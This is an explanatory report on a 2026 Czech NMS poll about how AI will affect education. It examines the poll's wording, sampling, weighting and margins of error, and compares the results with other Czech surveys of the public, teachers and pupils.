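# The 2026 Czech survey on AI and the quality of education

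## What the survey asked and what people answered

In late August and early September 2026, the Czech polling agency NMS asked roughly a thousand adults how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect education. Nearly half expected it to harm the quality of education, and 30% expected it to help. Sixty-one percent said schools should teach pupils to work with AI. Only 13% wanted AI to take over marking tests from teachers.

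The figures come from *Polovina Čechů se bojí, že umělá inteligence sníží kvalitu vzdělávání* ("Half of Czechs fear that artificial intelligence will lower the quality of education"), an article Markéta Plíhalová wrote for one of the weekly magazine Respekt's newsletters on 9 November 2026. NMS collected the answers online, and the article describes the sample as representative of the adult population. The news site Novinky had covered the survey some days earlier.

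### The agency, the technology and the schools

NMS Market Research is a private company. ROR's *NMS Market Research (Czechia)*, an entry in an international register of research organisations, lists it in Prague. It began as Network Media Service, a joint venture of sociologists and IT specialists, according to a history of the trade by SIMAR, the Czech association of polling and market research agencies. Much of its work is commercial. It has helped large companies improve their products and customer service since 1999, according to a short profile in Research World. NMS belongs to SIMAR, which holds its members to common quality standards, as described in the association's *Iniciativa PRO VÝZKUM startuje*. In 2012 NMS and two other agencies merged their online panels, the groups of people who have agreed to answer internet surveys, into a firm that now trades as National Sample, according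 to StartUs' *National Sample*, a business directory entry. Respekt does not name the panel used for the AI survey.

Czech newspaper readers are more likely to know NMS for its election polls. Blesk's *Průzkum* (2026) reported that the NMS poll for the daily Právo in September 2026, at about the time of the AI survey, put the ANO movement first with 31% of the vote. Readers can eventually check such a poll against an election result, but nobody will ever count the whole country's opinions on AI in schools, so they have to judge the education survey by its method and wording.

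The AI in the survey is almost certainly generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot that produces text, images or code in response to instructions in ordinary language. It composes replies from patterns learned from large collections of text and pictures. Replies read fluently even when they are wrong. Most people first encountered the technology after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. More than half of people in Czechia aged 16 and over now use AI applications, according to Prague Daily News' *More Than Half of Czech Republic’s Population Uses AI* (2026), so many of NMS's respondents could draw on some experience of their own.

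Children use generative AI mainly for schoolwork. Masaryk University's *Generative artificial intelligence through the eyes of Czech children and adolescents* (2026), which drew on more than 2,600 responses from 9- to 17-year-olds, found that writing essays or reports was the most common use, at 42%, followed by summarising or explaining longer texts, at 39%. Parents and grandparents who answered the NMS survey may well have had this kind of use in mind, and may not have considered how teachers use AI in class.

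Czech children attend basic school for nine years, from about age 6 to 15, and then go on to secondary school. This may be a vocational school or a gymnázium, an academic school that prepares pupils for university. Some children move to a gymnázium before they finish basic school. University applicants need the maturita, the secondary school leaving examination. Some vocational schools offer the maturita, and those that end without it train pupils for a trade.

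The choice of further schooling at 15 matters a great deal to Czech families, and in 2026 politicians were debating whether to move it earlier by abolishing the ninth year of school. Týden's *Méně experimentů, více kvality* (2026) describes an August survey by another agency, STEM/MARK, in which nearly two-thirds of respondents opposed the idea. Two-thirds worried that children would have to make this choice a year earlier.

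NMS asked about the quality of "education" in general, at least as Respekt reports it, so one respondent could have been thinking of a seven-year-old learning to read and another of an apprentice electrician or a university student.

### Quality, teaching and marking

About 30% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the quality of education, and nearly half expected a negative one. The remaining respondents, a little over a fifth, presumably expected no effect, expected effects that cancel out, or did not know. Respekt doesn't give the exact share for this group or for those who expected a negative effect. It also doesn't break down the answers by strength of opinion, so people who expected a slight decline are grouped with those who expected a severe one.

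"Quality" is a loose word. It can mean how much pupils know when they leave school, how well teachers teach, or whether a good mark still certifies anything. In *Evaluation of the quality of education* (2025), a survey by CVVM, the Czech Academy of Sciences' polling centre, about two-thirds of people called the level of education in Czech schools very or rather good. Respondents rated gymnázia and universities best and vocational training schools worst. Many of NMS's pessimists therefore probably expect AI to damage something they think works reasonably well. The public also cares about quality. In the STEM/MARK survey, nearly two-thirds wanted the government to attend to the quality of teaching and to what children learn, while 6% wanted it to pursue the abolition of the ninth year.

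The 61% on teaching is the sum of two answers, "definitely yes" and "rather yes". Respekt does not report how many people gave each answer, so the figure could reflect strong public demand for a new element in schooling, if most said "definitely", or little more than a polite lack of objection, if most said "rather". The remaining 39% includes the people who said no and any who were undecided.

The question, as reported, does not specify an age, a subject or a number of hours. Someone who wants a few lessons for 15-year-olds on the mistakes chatbots make and someone who wants AI in every subject from the first year could both answer yes.

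Marking drew the least support of the three. NMS asked whether AI should take over correcting *písemky* from teachers, and 13% were in favour. *Písemky* are the written classroom tests that Czech pupils sit throughout the year. The other 87% again includes an unknown number of undecided people. The wording probably matters, because "take over" implies that the teacher hands the job to a machine. Respondents who dislike that might accept software that proposes a mark for the teacher to check, but the 13% doesn't show how many would.

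In Respekt, Plíhalová describes the mood as a kind of resignation, in which people expect nothing good from the rise of AI but accept that children will have to learn to work with it. The published totals fit that reading as well as others, because they show how many people gave each answer but not how many gave a particular pair of answers.

Since 61% want AI taught and only 30% expect it to improve education, at least 31% of the sample want it taught without expecting any improvement. This group includes people who expect no change. Plíhalová's description exactly fits only those who expect harm and want AI taught anyway, who could make up anywhere from a tenth to nearly half of the sample.

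Those two opinions are compatible. A person who thinks chatbots will weaken pupils' writing can want schools to teach proper use for that very reason. Another may expect AI to harm schooling and still want children prepared for jobs in which everyone uses it. Resignation is one of several possible motives, and Respekt reports no question about motives.

### Differences between generations

Men and women gave similar answers, and for the most part the generations did too. The one exception Respekt reports on quality is that millennials were more optimistic than the other generations, but it does not say by how much.

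Millennials are usually defined as people born between roughly 1981 and 1996, and Generation Z as those born from about 1997. Louda uses "millennials" for the same range, people now aged 30 to 45, in *Přichází zlom?*, an article for the Czech IT magazine Computertrends. In a survey of adults, Generation Z therefore means people aged 18 to about 29. Respekt does not give the limits NMS used, which may differ from these by a year or two.

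Among millennials, 67% wanted schools to cover the use of AI, compared with 61% of all respondents. Part of that gap could be due to chance, because each generation makes up only part of the thousand-person sample. Respekt describes Generation Z as more critical and reports that 36% of them would keep AI out of lessons.

The millennial figure counts supporters, while the Generation Z figure counts opponents, so the two can't be compared directly. If 67% of millennials were in favour, at most 33% were against, so opposition in Generation Z was at least three points higher. This is the only gap that the published figures establish. Support in Generation Z may have been as high as 64%, slightly above the national figure, or well below it if many were undecided. In either case, the figures don't show that Generation Z has turned against AI lessons.

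Lucie Režná of NMS offered Respekt some explanations. Režná said that millennials often use AI at work and that many have children at school, so they may see lessons in AI as preparation for the labour market their children will enter. Režná suggested that young adults in Generation Z may feel able to learn what they need without a school's help. They may also have picked up a negative attitude from schools, which in Režná's view still mostly disapprove of AI or forbid it.

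All of this is conjecture, and the survey, as reported, did not test any of it. It could have done so simply by asking people whether they use AI at work and whether they have a child at school, then comparing the answers within one generation.

Accenture figures reported by Louda give some support to the account of millennials. In 2026, 30% of them used generative AI regularly, up from 28% a year before and the highest share of any age group. The rest of the account better explains why millennials would want AI taught than how they answered on whether it will raise the quality of education, the question on which they stood apart most clearly. A parent who regards AI as job training has a reason to want it taught, but no obvious reason to expect it to improve education.

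Režná's remark about schools can apply only to the youngest respondents, roughly those from 18 to 22. Respondents aged 23 or more were at least 19 when ChatGPT appeared, past the usual age for finishing secondary school, so no basic or secondary school teacher can have discouraged them from using it, though a university lecturer might have. For the youngest, the evidence is mixed. Bate's *Survey*, for Radio Prague, reported that about a third of pupils aged 11 to 19 told the research institute STEM that teachers discouraged or forbade the use of AI, while about a quarter had been given a task that involved working with it. The share of schools that gave their teachers some support with AI also rose quickly, from 62% to 91% in a year, according to Hospodářské noviny's *AI ve výuce není podvádění, říkají odborníci. Školy však potřebují jasná pravidla* (2026).

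The suggestion that young adults prefer to teach themselves is harder to check. Louda's article points to another possibility, that Generation Z is losing interest in the technology. People who are less interested in a tool have less reason to want lessons in it. But this is also a guess about NMS's respondents, because it is based on data about other people.

### How the press put it

According to Respekt's headline, half of Czechs fear that AI will lower the quality of education. The article gives the figure as "nearly half", a minor difference. The word "fear" changes the meaning more, because NMS's respondents predicted a negative effect and Respekt reports no question about how they felt. Some may be frightened for their children, while others may expect schools to get a little worse without worrying about it.

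The first part of Novinky's headline, *Češi se bojí vlivu AI na kvalitu vzdělávání* ("Czechs fear AI's effect on the quality of education"), uses the same verb but omits the fraction, so it attributes to Czechs in general a view held by somewhat less than half the sample. The rest of the headline adds that Czechs would not let AI mark tests either. The survey supports that claim much better, since only 13% were in favour of letting AI mark them.

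The only thing a majority favoured was teaching the use of AI in schools, which 61% want. Neither headline includes this result, though both outlets report it directly below, Respekt with a figure ("over 60 percent") and Novinky in words. A headline about it would have been just as accurate and would have given readers who skim headlines a different idea of what Czechs think about AI in schools.

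## How a thousand online answers become a national figure

Both headlines are about Czechs in general. There are more than eight million Czech adults, and NMS questioned about a thousand of them. To turn such answers into a national percentage, an agency recruits or hires a panel, invites some of its members, fills quotas, weights the answers and reports the result. Errors can occur at every step, and a newspaper reader would notice very few of them.

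Respekt calls the sample representative but doesn't give the exact number of respondents, the quotas, the weights or the full wording of the questions. NMS almost certainly has this information. In a report on political campaigning, NMS (2025) printed the full wording of its questions on ethics in politics, gave the number of respondents (1,001) and broke the answers down by sex, age, education and social class.

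### Recruiting and inviting

National Sample, the panel firm that NMS created with two other agencies, is a fair example of how a Czech panel works, whether or not NMS used it for the AI survey. According to its *Why work with us*, the firm has recruited about 30% of its members offline and the rest online. It checks newcomers' phone numbers by text message and uses camera software to check their age and sex. Members earn small rewards and may take part in at most three surveys a week and 45 a year. The firm scores their answers for speed and consistency, among other things, and expels people who repeatedly score badly. Norstat (2026), the data collection company that bought National Sample in March, reports over 3 million interviews a year across 3,000 projects in several countries. That averages about a thousand per project, so the NMS survey was of ordinary size.

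These checks catch fraud and carelessness, but they have little effect on who joins a panel. People aged 18 to 29 made up only 4% of another Czech agency's panel, according to SC&C's *PANEL BOOK 2025* (2025), compared with 14.7% of the sample in a Kantar election survey published by the public broadcaster Česká televize (2026). People without the maturita, the school-leaving examination, made up 29% of SC&C's panel and 42% of Kantar's sample. That gap matters in a survey about education because people without the maturita may judge schools differently from those who passed it.

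An agency can correct for gaps in age and education, but it is harder to correct for traits that no register records. Everyone who answers an online survey uses the internet and is willing to fill in forms on a screen, which is bound to matter more for a survey on AI than for one on school meals. If NMS's respondents are more comfortable with technology than other Czechs of the same age and education, the published figures probably understate the country's pessimism.

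NMS could look for this bias by asking its respondents how often they use AI and comparing the answers with those from a survey that recruits differently. *Umělá inteligence (AI)* (Katrňáková and Marek, 2026) reports one such survey by CVVM, whose sample starts from randomly drawn addresses. CVVM did 23 of the 1,031 interviews in person.

### Filling quotas

To build a quota sample, an agency recruits people until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. In an annex to a public contract, STEM/MARK says its staff track the number of finished interviews and target invitations and reminders at groups that are running short. If a group still falls short, they collect more interviews from that group alone. In a tender for a study of about 2,000 people, Charles University in Prague (Univerzita Karlova, 2023) assumed that the supplier would have to find at least 500 of them outside existing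 panels to meet the quotas.

For an election survey in August 2025, Ipsos (2025) named its panel, gave the exact dates and number of respondents (1,095), and listed quotas for sex, age, education, region and size of town. It also interlocked some of these quotas, setting targets for combinations such as young women or older people with degrees. Without interlocking, an agency can meet its target for women and its target for under-30s even if nearly all of its under-30s are men.

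In Czech press reports, a "representative" sample usually means one that matches the population on traits like these. A sample can match on all five and still be skewed, because within each group the agency takes whoever answers. A retired villager who belongs to an internet panel and replies within a day may view chatbots differently from their neighbours. This kind of error would show only if the answers were compared with some outside fact, such as an election result, and not in a table of ages and regions.

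The national figure also depends on how NMS defined the population. Česká televize (2025) published a method sheet for an earlier online survey that NMS did for Novinky. It defines the population as Czech citizens over 18. If NMS used the same definition here, the survey left out foreign residents, including Ukrainian parents with children in Czech schools.

### Weighting the answers

Quotas are rarely met exactly, so after the interviews the agency usually gives each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If an agency used no quotas and interviewed a thousand people from a panel with SC&C's age structure, it would have 40 people under 30, while 147 would match Kantar's figures. Each of the 40 would get a weight of about 3.7, and each older respondent about 0.89.

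The age totals would then look right, but one 22-year-old with unusual opinions would count as nearly four people. Katrňáková and Marek allow no weight above 3. Weighting also makes a sample behave like a smaller one. The usual approximation of its effective size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, a thousand weighted interviews give about as much precision as 770 unweighted ones.

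Polling agencies use their judgement to choose which traits to weight by. Kantar weighted a September 2025 election survey by sex, age, region, size of town and education, according to a method sheet from Česká televize (2025). It also took account of how people had voted in 2021, how willing they were to vote again and, for the internet interviews, household income. Another agency could weight the same answers by other traits and publish somewhat different percentages. Respekt doesn't report whether NMS weighted the AI survey.

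### The margin of error

Even a perfectly run survey would give slightly different results if the agency repeated it with a fresh thousand people. The margin of error is the range that this luck of the draw produces around a percentage, usually stated so that it covers the true figure in 95 surveys out of 100:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. For n = 1,000, the margin is about ±3.1 percentage points for a share of 50%, ±3.0 for 61% and ±2.1 for 13%. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents, because n is under a square root.

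The main results are safe by this measure. Respekt says only that "nearly half" expect harm. If the share was 48%, it was 18 points above the 30% who expect AI to help. The margin for the gap between two answers to the same question is wider than for either answer alone, because a respondent who switches answers changes both figures. Here it is about ±5.4 points, well below the 18-point gap. The 61% who want AI taught are clearly a majority. With its margin, the 48% who expect harm could be anywhere from about 45% to 51%, so the "half of Czechs" in Respekt's headline is statistically fair.

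The result for millennials is much less certain. NMS found that 67% of them wanted AI taught, but Respekt doesn't report how many were surveyed. People aged 30 to 44, roughly the millennials, made up 24.9% of Kantar's sample, so it is reasonable to assume 250 out of 1,000. About 168 millennials would then have been in favour, out of 610 people in the whole sample. That leaves about 442 of the other 750, or 59%. Millennials would be 8 points more favourable than everyone else, with a margin of error of about ±6.8 points, so the difference is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

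The survey is weak evidence that millennials are keener on AI lessons than other Czechs, though they may well be. If the 67% and 61% were rounded from 66.5% and 61.5%, the gap shrinks to 6.7 points and is no longer statistically significant. The same would happen if weighting cut the effective sample by a third. NMS also compared four generations on three questions, which makes twelve comparisons. In twelve unrelated comparisons, chance alone produces at least one "significant" difference nearly half the time.

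Generation Z is an even smaller group, perhaps 150 people, so the figure of 36% who would keep AI out of lessons has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. In groups this small, chance could easily produce the gap of at least three points between Generation Z and millennials on this question.

### What the margin leaves out

The margin-of-error formula is strictly valid only for a simple random sample, the most basic kind of probability sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Nobody knows the chance that a given Czech would end up in NMS's survey, and people who never joined the panel had no chance. Agencies use the formula anyway. Kantar stated an error of ±1.2 points for an opinion held by 5% of its 1,200 respondents, which is exactly what the formula gives, although three in ten interviews came from an internet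 quota sample and Kantar had weighted all the data. A published margin is best read as the minimum error to expect.

Election results give some idea of how accurate NMS's polls are. In its last poll before the October 2025 parliamentary election, NMS put the winning ANO movement at 29.5%, and ANO received 34.5%. The nationalist party SPD stood at 13.1% in the poll and received 7.8%. Spolu, the main coalition in the outgoing government, did almost six points better than in the poll. *Opinion Poll by NMS for Novinky, 24–28 September 2025* (2025), a web page of calculations on the poll, gives ranges of 25.9–33.4% for ANO and 10.5–16.0% for SPD, which should cover the true figure 99 times in 100. Both parties' results fell outside these ranges. Across the seven largest parties and coalitions, the average miss was 3 points.

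Election polls have extra sources of error, because some people decide late and others don't vote. The other Czech agencies' final polls also put ANO too low and SPD too high, so NMS was not unusually inaccurate. It also got ANO's lead over Spolu right to within a point. But NMS used the same kind of sample as in the AI survey and was off by five points or more for three parties, and chance in sampling doesn't explain errors that large.

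American researchers have made the same check with facts other than votes. Mercer and Lau of the Pew Research Center compared online surveys with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government statistics, in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023). Panels that anyone could join were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and panels recruited by random sampling by 2.6. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young adults* (2024), by Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, describes an open panel on which 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Czech panels may contain fewer false answers, but NMS's figure for Generation Z comes from the age group in which open panels have been least accurate.

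It seems sensible to allow five or six points either way on the NMS totals, about double the textbook margin of error. With that allowance, a majority still supports AI lessons and few people support AI marking. Pessimists still outnumber optimists, even if both figures are off by that much in opposite directions. The eight-point difference between millennials and everyone else is too small to rely on.

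### Answers written by machines

Generative AI has brought online surveys a new source of error. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that takes surveys by itself while keeping to an invented age, education and background. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions that agencies use to catch bots and people who answer without reading. A text message or a camera can confirm that a real person opened the account, but neither stops that person from collecting rewards for questionnaires filled in by software.

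Zhang, Xu and Alvero found in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) that about a third of participants on the research platform Prolific had used a chatbot to help answer questions that required a written answer. The NMS questions, as reported, needed only a click, so respondents had little reason to ask for help, and fully automated respondents are the more relevant risk.

Programs posing as respondents could distort a low figure more than a high one. If 50 of the thousand NMS respondents were programs and all 50 favoured AI marking, support among the 950 people would be 8.4% rather than the reported 13%, so more than a third of the reported support would be fake. If the same programs had all favoured AI lessons, support among the people would be 59% rather than 61%. Nothing published suggests that this happened, but Respekt doesn't mention any checks for it, and a well-built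 program would avoid ordinary signs of cheating, such as implausible speed or contradictory answers.

### What the questions left open

"Quality of education" can mean so many things that two people who agree entirely about AI can still answer differently, and a bigger and more accurate sample would not fix that. In its survey on schools, CVVM avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about each type of school separately. It also asked which areas education should develop and how well the system develops them. NMS could similarly have asked whether AI would change how well pupils write, how much they remember or how far an employer can trust their marks.

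"Artificial intelligence" is a loose term as well. Katrňáková and Marek told respondents they meant generative AI and named ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. If NMS gave a definition, neither newspaper report mentions it.

The meaning of the 13% figure on marking depends on how the question was worded. Respekt describes AI taking over from teachers, while Novinky describes a vision in which AI would ease teachers' work and mark tests for them. Helping overworked teachers is a more appealing idea than replacing them, so if the question presented AI as help, 13% is very low.

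A question offering several levels of automation would separate people who want no software at all from those who would accept some help. For its survey *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), CVVM asked people where they thought AI should operate and how much autonomy it should have. For school tests, the choices might run from software that underlines likely mistakes, through software that proposes a mark, to software that decides it. Some people might also reject AI marking, however well it worked, because they do not want the software to have pupils' data. Prothero (2025), in *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*, reports that nearly seven in ten American parents opposed giving AI software access to data such as pupils' grades and assessments.

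The question on lessons, by contrast, probably overstated support, because it is easy to agree that schools should teach something useful. If NMS had asked which subject should give up an hour a week for AI, fewer people might have supported the lessons.

Agencies can measure wording effects by giving two versions of a question to random halves of the sample. With 500 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points, so a large wording effect would be easy to detect. Question order can matter too, since people who have just answered several questions about cheating will probably view AI in schools more negatively. Respekt doesn't report the question order or any split-sample experiment.

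### How many people hold both views

The published totals limit how many people can fit Plíhalová's description of expecting harm but wanting AI taught anyway. Suppose again that 48% expect harm. Adding the 61% who want AI taught gives 109%, which is 9 points over 100%, so at least 9% must hold both views. At most 48% can, because only that many expect harm.

| | Expect harm and want AI taught (% of all adults) | Want AI taught, among those who expect harm | Want AI taught, among everyone else |
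|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 9% | 19% | 100% |
| No link between the two views | 29% | 61% | 61% |
| Largest possible overlap | 48% | 100% | 25% |

Neither extreme is believable. The lowest possible overlap would require everyone who doesn't expect harm to want AI lessons. The highest would require everyone who expects harm to want them, but only a quarter of the rest. If the two views were unrelated, the overlap would be 29%.

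The two answers are most likely linked, with people who expect AI to damage education less keen than others to have it taught. In that case, fewer than 29% of adults hold both views, as the resigned Czech in Respekt's opening lines does. The share could also be higher than 29%, if many people want lessons because they expect harm. NMS could settle this by cross-tabulating the two questions, since the same thousand people answered both.

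## What other surveys of the Czech public, teachers and pupils show

In late March and early April 2026, CVVM included questions on AI in its regular survey for the first time, asking 1,031 randomly selected people aged 15 and over how far they agreed with a dozen statements. Katrňáková and Marek report that 81% agreed that using AI worsens the ability to think and decide, and 61% agreed that the Czech Republic should support the development of AI. These shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must hold both opinions. For the similar pair of opinions in the NMS survey, that AI will harm education and that it should be taught, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 9%.

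People agreed more strongly that AI weakens thinking than that the country should support it. Thirty-five percent "definitely" agreed that AI weakens thinking, and about 14% disagreed. On whether the country should support AI, 14% "definitely" agreed and another 47% "rather" agreed. NMS's published totals don't allow this kind of comparison.

None of CVVM's statements mentions schools. Someone can believe that chatbots make office workers lazy and still trust teachers to keep children thinking, which may be one reason why 81% agreed with CVVM's statement while just under half of NMS's respondents expected worse education. People also tend to agree with survey statements, so 81% may be somewhat too high. It can't be wildly too high for that reason, since two-thirds of the same respondents disagreed with the statement that AI is overrated and won't have much influence.

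The statement closest to NMS's question about AI lessons was that people who do not learn to control AI will have big problems. Fifty-two percent of respondents agreed (10% definitely and 42% "rather") and 36% disagreed, compared with the 61% who told NMS that schools should teach the use of AI. Some supporters of lessons probably have a milder reason than avoiding "big problems", such as thinking that a useful skill belongs in school. The 61% who want the state to support AI's development match NMS's 61% only by coincidence, since a person can favour public money for AI companies and still not want chatbots in class.

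### Regular users worry too

About half of the respondents in the CVVM survey used AI at least once a week. Of these weekly users, 79% agreed that AI weakens thinking, compared with 85% of people who used it less often or never. The two groups differed much more on other statements. Three-quarters of weekly users expected AI to help them in their working lives, compared with 30% of the rest, and 74% wanted the country to support its development, compared with 49%.

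Katrňáková and Marek don't report asking regular users why they worry. Some may have noticed that they now ask a chatbot about things they used to work out alone. Others may have been thinking of other people, perhaps their own children. Whatever the reasons, pessimism about AI's effect on thinking doesn't come mainly from people who have never tried AI.

This also helps to judge the bias in an online panel whose members use AI more than the rest of the country. Suppose 65% of NMS's respondents used AI weekly, compared with 51% of CVVM's. If users and non-users differed as they do in the CVVM survey, the extra users would raise support for AI's development by about 3.5 points and lower the share who think AI weakens thinking by less than 1 point. If users and non-users differ similarly in their opinions on education, such a panel would probably have inflated NMS's figure for AI lessons more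 than it reduced the figure for expected harm.

CVVM also asked people to name the risks and benefits of AI for humanity in their own words. Weaker thinking, laziness and dependence on AI were the most common group of risks, at 30%, ahead of disinformation at 23% and lost jobs at 16%. Education, study and learning came up as a benefit in only 7% of answers, so few Czechs seem to think of education as an area where AI does good unless someone raises the subject. When NMS asked about education directly, 30% expected AI to have a positive effect on it.

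The youngest respondents used AI most, with 45% of people aged 15 to 29 using it at least once a day, compared with 29% of those in their thirties and 3% of those aged 65 or more. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that Generation Z is losing interest in AI. Režná's account is that millennials value AI lessons partly because they use AI at work. The figures make this less convincing as a general rule, because if frequent use by itself made people want lessons, Generation Z should want them most. However, CVVM did not separate use at work from other use, and its youngest group includes 15- to 17-year-olds, whom a survey of adults leaves out.

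### Education as a special case

More Czechs have positive than negative expectations of AI in everyday life, according to a survey in nine European countries by CEDMO, a research centre on digital media led by Charles University. In November and December 2025, the agency Ipsos asked quota samples from online panels, including 1,747 Czechs aged 15 and over, to rate their overall expectations on a seven-point scale. Thirty-eight percent of Czechs chose the positive side, 30% the negative side and 32% the midpoint.

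Optimists outnumbered pessimists there by 8 points, while in the NMS survey pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly 20. Both agencies used online samples, so recruitment can explain little of the reversal. The answer scale and the nine months between the surveys may explain part of it, since a midpoint lets mild pessimists choose a neutral answer. But the reversal is large enough to suggest that many Czechs who are relaxed about AI in daily life worry about it in education. The CVVM answers suggest a plausible reason, which is that people welcome a tool that saves effort at work or at home, but schools exist partly to make children put in effort.

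### What teachers do with AI

The largest recent survey of Czech teachers comes from the National Pedagogical Institute (NPI ČR), the state body that supports schools and trains teachers. *Digitální vzdělávání ve školách* (2026) ("Digital education in schools") presents answers from 4,997 teachers and from 1,183 heads or deputy heads, one per school. The institute invited every basic school, gymnázium and secondary vocational school in the country, about 5,640 in all, between 25 August and 30 September 2025.

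Taking part was voluntary, and the questionnaire took about half an hour. Heads answered at roughly one school in five. They also decided whether to pass the teachers' version on to their staff, and teachers answered at 838 schools, or 15% of those invited. Heads with no interest in digital teaching had little reason to do either. The institute found that participating basic schools and gymnázia had adopted the new computing curriculum slightly earlier than the national average. Its figures on the use of AI are therefore probably a little too high, and the large number of teachers in the sample doesn't correct this.

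In 2023, 29% of teachers at basic schools and gymnázia used AI. The figure was 54% in 2024, when the survey also included vocational schools, and more than 80% in 2025. Among teachers who used AI in 2025, about a third used it regularly, nearly half occasionally and a fifth only rarely.

Teachers use AI mainly to prepare lessons. Of the teachers who used AI in 2025, 80% prepared lessons with it at least once a month, and 54% used it during lessons that often. In August 2026 Hospodářské noviny reported the 54% as a share of teachers, but it is a share of only those who use AI. Among all teachers, 44% used AI in lessons at least monthly, which was still a minority.

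Teacher training in AI has not kept up with use. Schools offered their staff far more support with AI in 2025 than a year earlier, yet the share of teachers who had attended training stayed at about two-thirds. NPI ČR infers that mostly the same teachers keep returning to learn more. Since over 80% of teachers use AI and 69% have had training, at least one teacher in ten uses it without training. Sixty-eight percent want to learn more about AI, more than for any other topic the institute asked about.

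At 61% of schools, individual teachers decide how AI may be used. Just under a third have school-wide rules that list the permitted uses, and 8% had not yet dealt with the matter. Only a tenth have a written AI strategy, ranging from 17% of gymnázia to 7% of basic schools. Veronika Lucká Loosová, the institute's spokeswoman, told Hospodářské noviny that teachers often lack a basic framework of school rules and enough guidance from the head teacher. Forty percent of teachers said that unclear criteria for assessing work made with AI kept them from using AI in lessons more often or more effectively.

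These findings all describe the start of the 2025/26 school year. In mid-August 2026 Hospodářské noviny still named that survey as the institute's latest, so the best national data on teachers are a year older than the NMS survey. Much can change in a year, as the share of users rose by 25 points or more in each of two years. That share was already above 80% and has little room left to rise, but the shares of teachers who use AI in class, or who let pupils use it, could have changed much more.

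### Why teachers seem less worried than the public

Teachers and the public appear to disagree sharply about AI's effect on the quality of education. NPI ČR states in its summary of findings that 7% of teachers admit a negative effect on the quality of teaching, while a quarter see a positive one. Nearly half of NMS's respondents expected harm. It looks as though teachers know from experience that the public's fears are exaggerated.

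The detailed results give a different picture, because the question covered only the 44% of teachers in the sample who use AI in lessons at least once a month. The 7% who reported harm therefore make up about 3% of all teachers, and the quarter who reported a benefit about 11%. The result leaves out the other 56%. Depending on their views, the share of all teachers who think AI harms teaching could be anywhere from 3% to 59%, though it surely lies between those extremes.

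Teachers who use AI regularly in class are the least likely to think it harmful, but that group would exclude anyone who tried it, found that lessons got worse and stopped. Among teachers who keep AI out of their lessons, the most common reason was that they don't need it, either because their own methods work or because they reject it on principle. Others cited their pupils' age, their own lack of knowledge or the software's unreliability. Teachers who don't let pupils use AI often said they wanted to protect independent thinking, a concern that 81% of the public also expressed to CVVM.

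| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMS, 2026 | About 1,000 adults | AI's effect on the quality of education | Nearly half | 30% | A little over a fifth |
| CEDMO, 2025 | 1,747 Czechs aged 15 and over | AI in everyday life | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| NPI ČR, 2025 | Teachers who use AI in lessons at least monthly | AI's effect on the quality of teaching | 7% | About a quarter | About two-thirds |

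The surveys also asked about different subjects. NMS asked about *vzdělávání* (education as a whole), while the institute asked about *výuka* (teaching in lessons). Teachers who saw an improvement most often mentioned more varied lessons and more interested pupils, and they also valued faster preparation. These are real gains, but livelier lessons don't necessarily help pupils remember more.

Much of what the public fears would also happen out of teachers' sight. Among teachers who set homework and have come across AI, a quarter don't address its use in homework at all, compared with a tenth who ignore it in lessons. A teacher may honestly report that AI has improved lessons while a parent sees the same pupil copy an essay from a chatbot at home.

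More than two-fifths of teachers who use AI in class every month could not judge its effect on quality, which may be the most telling result, and another quarter saw no difference. In the NMS survey of the public, little more than a fifth of respondents chose neither harm nor benefit. Teachers with direct experience were thus much less ready to judge AI's effect than the public was to predict it. The pattern was similar in 2024, when 28% of teachers at basic schools and gymnázia saw a benefit and 6% saw harm, compared with 33% and 8% at vocational schools. Teachers' judgement doesn't seem to have become any clearer after a year of rapid growth in use.

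For a fair comparison, the institute would need to ask all teachers NMS's question, word for word. Until then, the safest conclusion is that teachers who regularly use AI in class rarely see harm in their own lessons, and that what other teachers expect is unknown.

Teachers and the public mostly agree, at least in principle, that children should learn to use AI. In the NMS survey, 61% were in favour of AI lessons. Teachers broadly agreed that somebody has to show pupils how to work with AI safely, and 69% saw this as a job for schools, while 22% saw it as a job for the family. Teachers also wanted to decide for themselves whether and how to bring AI into their lessons.

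### What pupils do with it

The best data on Czech children come from EU Kids Online, a European research network that studies how children use the internet. For its fifth round, trained interviewers from an agency gave an online questionnaire to 2,607 pupils aged 9 to 17 in 99 Czech schools in May and June 2025. Schoolwork was the most common use, and figures published by Masaryk University show that it rises quickly with age.

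| Used generative AI in the past month to | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12–14 | Ages 15–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write essays or stories for schoolwork | 24% | 48% | 54% |
| Summarise or explain a longer text | 16% | 40% | 61% |
| Do "something else" | 64% | 49% | 39% |

Almost half of pupils aged 12 to 14, most of whom are still in basic school, had used AI for written schoolwork within a month. The figures don't measure how much of the work AI did, so a pupil who asked for an outline counts the same as one who asked for a finished essay. In interviews with 16 teenagers, several said they rewrote or extended the text AI gave them. The group is small, and teenagers have a reason to describe their habits favourably to a researcher.

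The report also states that every child in the survey had used generative AI for at least one purpose in the past month, which is not believable. Children chose from a list of seven purposes and "something else", and the printed list has no box for children who had not used AI at all. They could skip the question or answer that they didn't know, but the published results exclude those answers. Nearly two-thirds of the 9- to 11-year-olds ticked "something else", far more than ticked any named activity. The researchers suggest that younger children may use AI in ways the list missed or may find it hard to describe what they do, but some of them probably ticked it just to give an answer.

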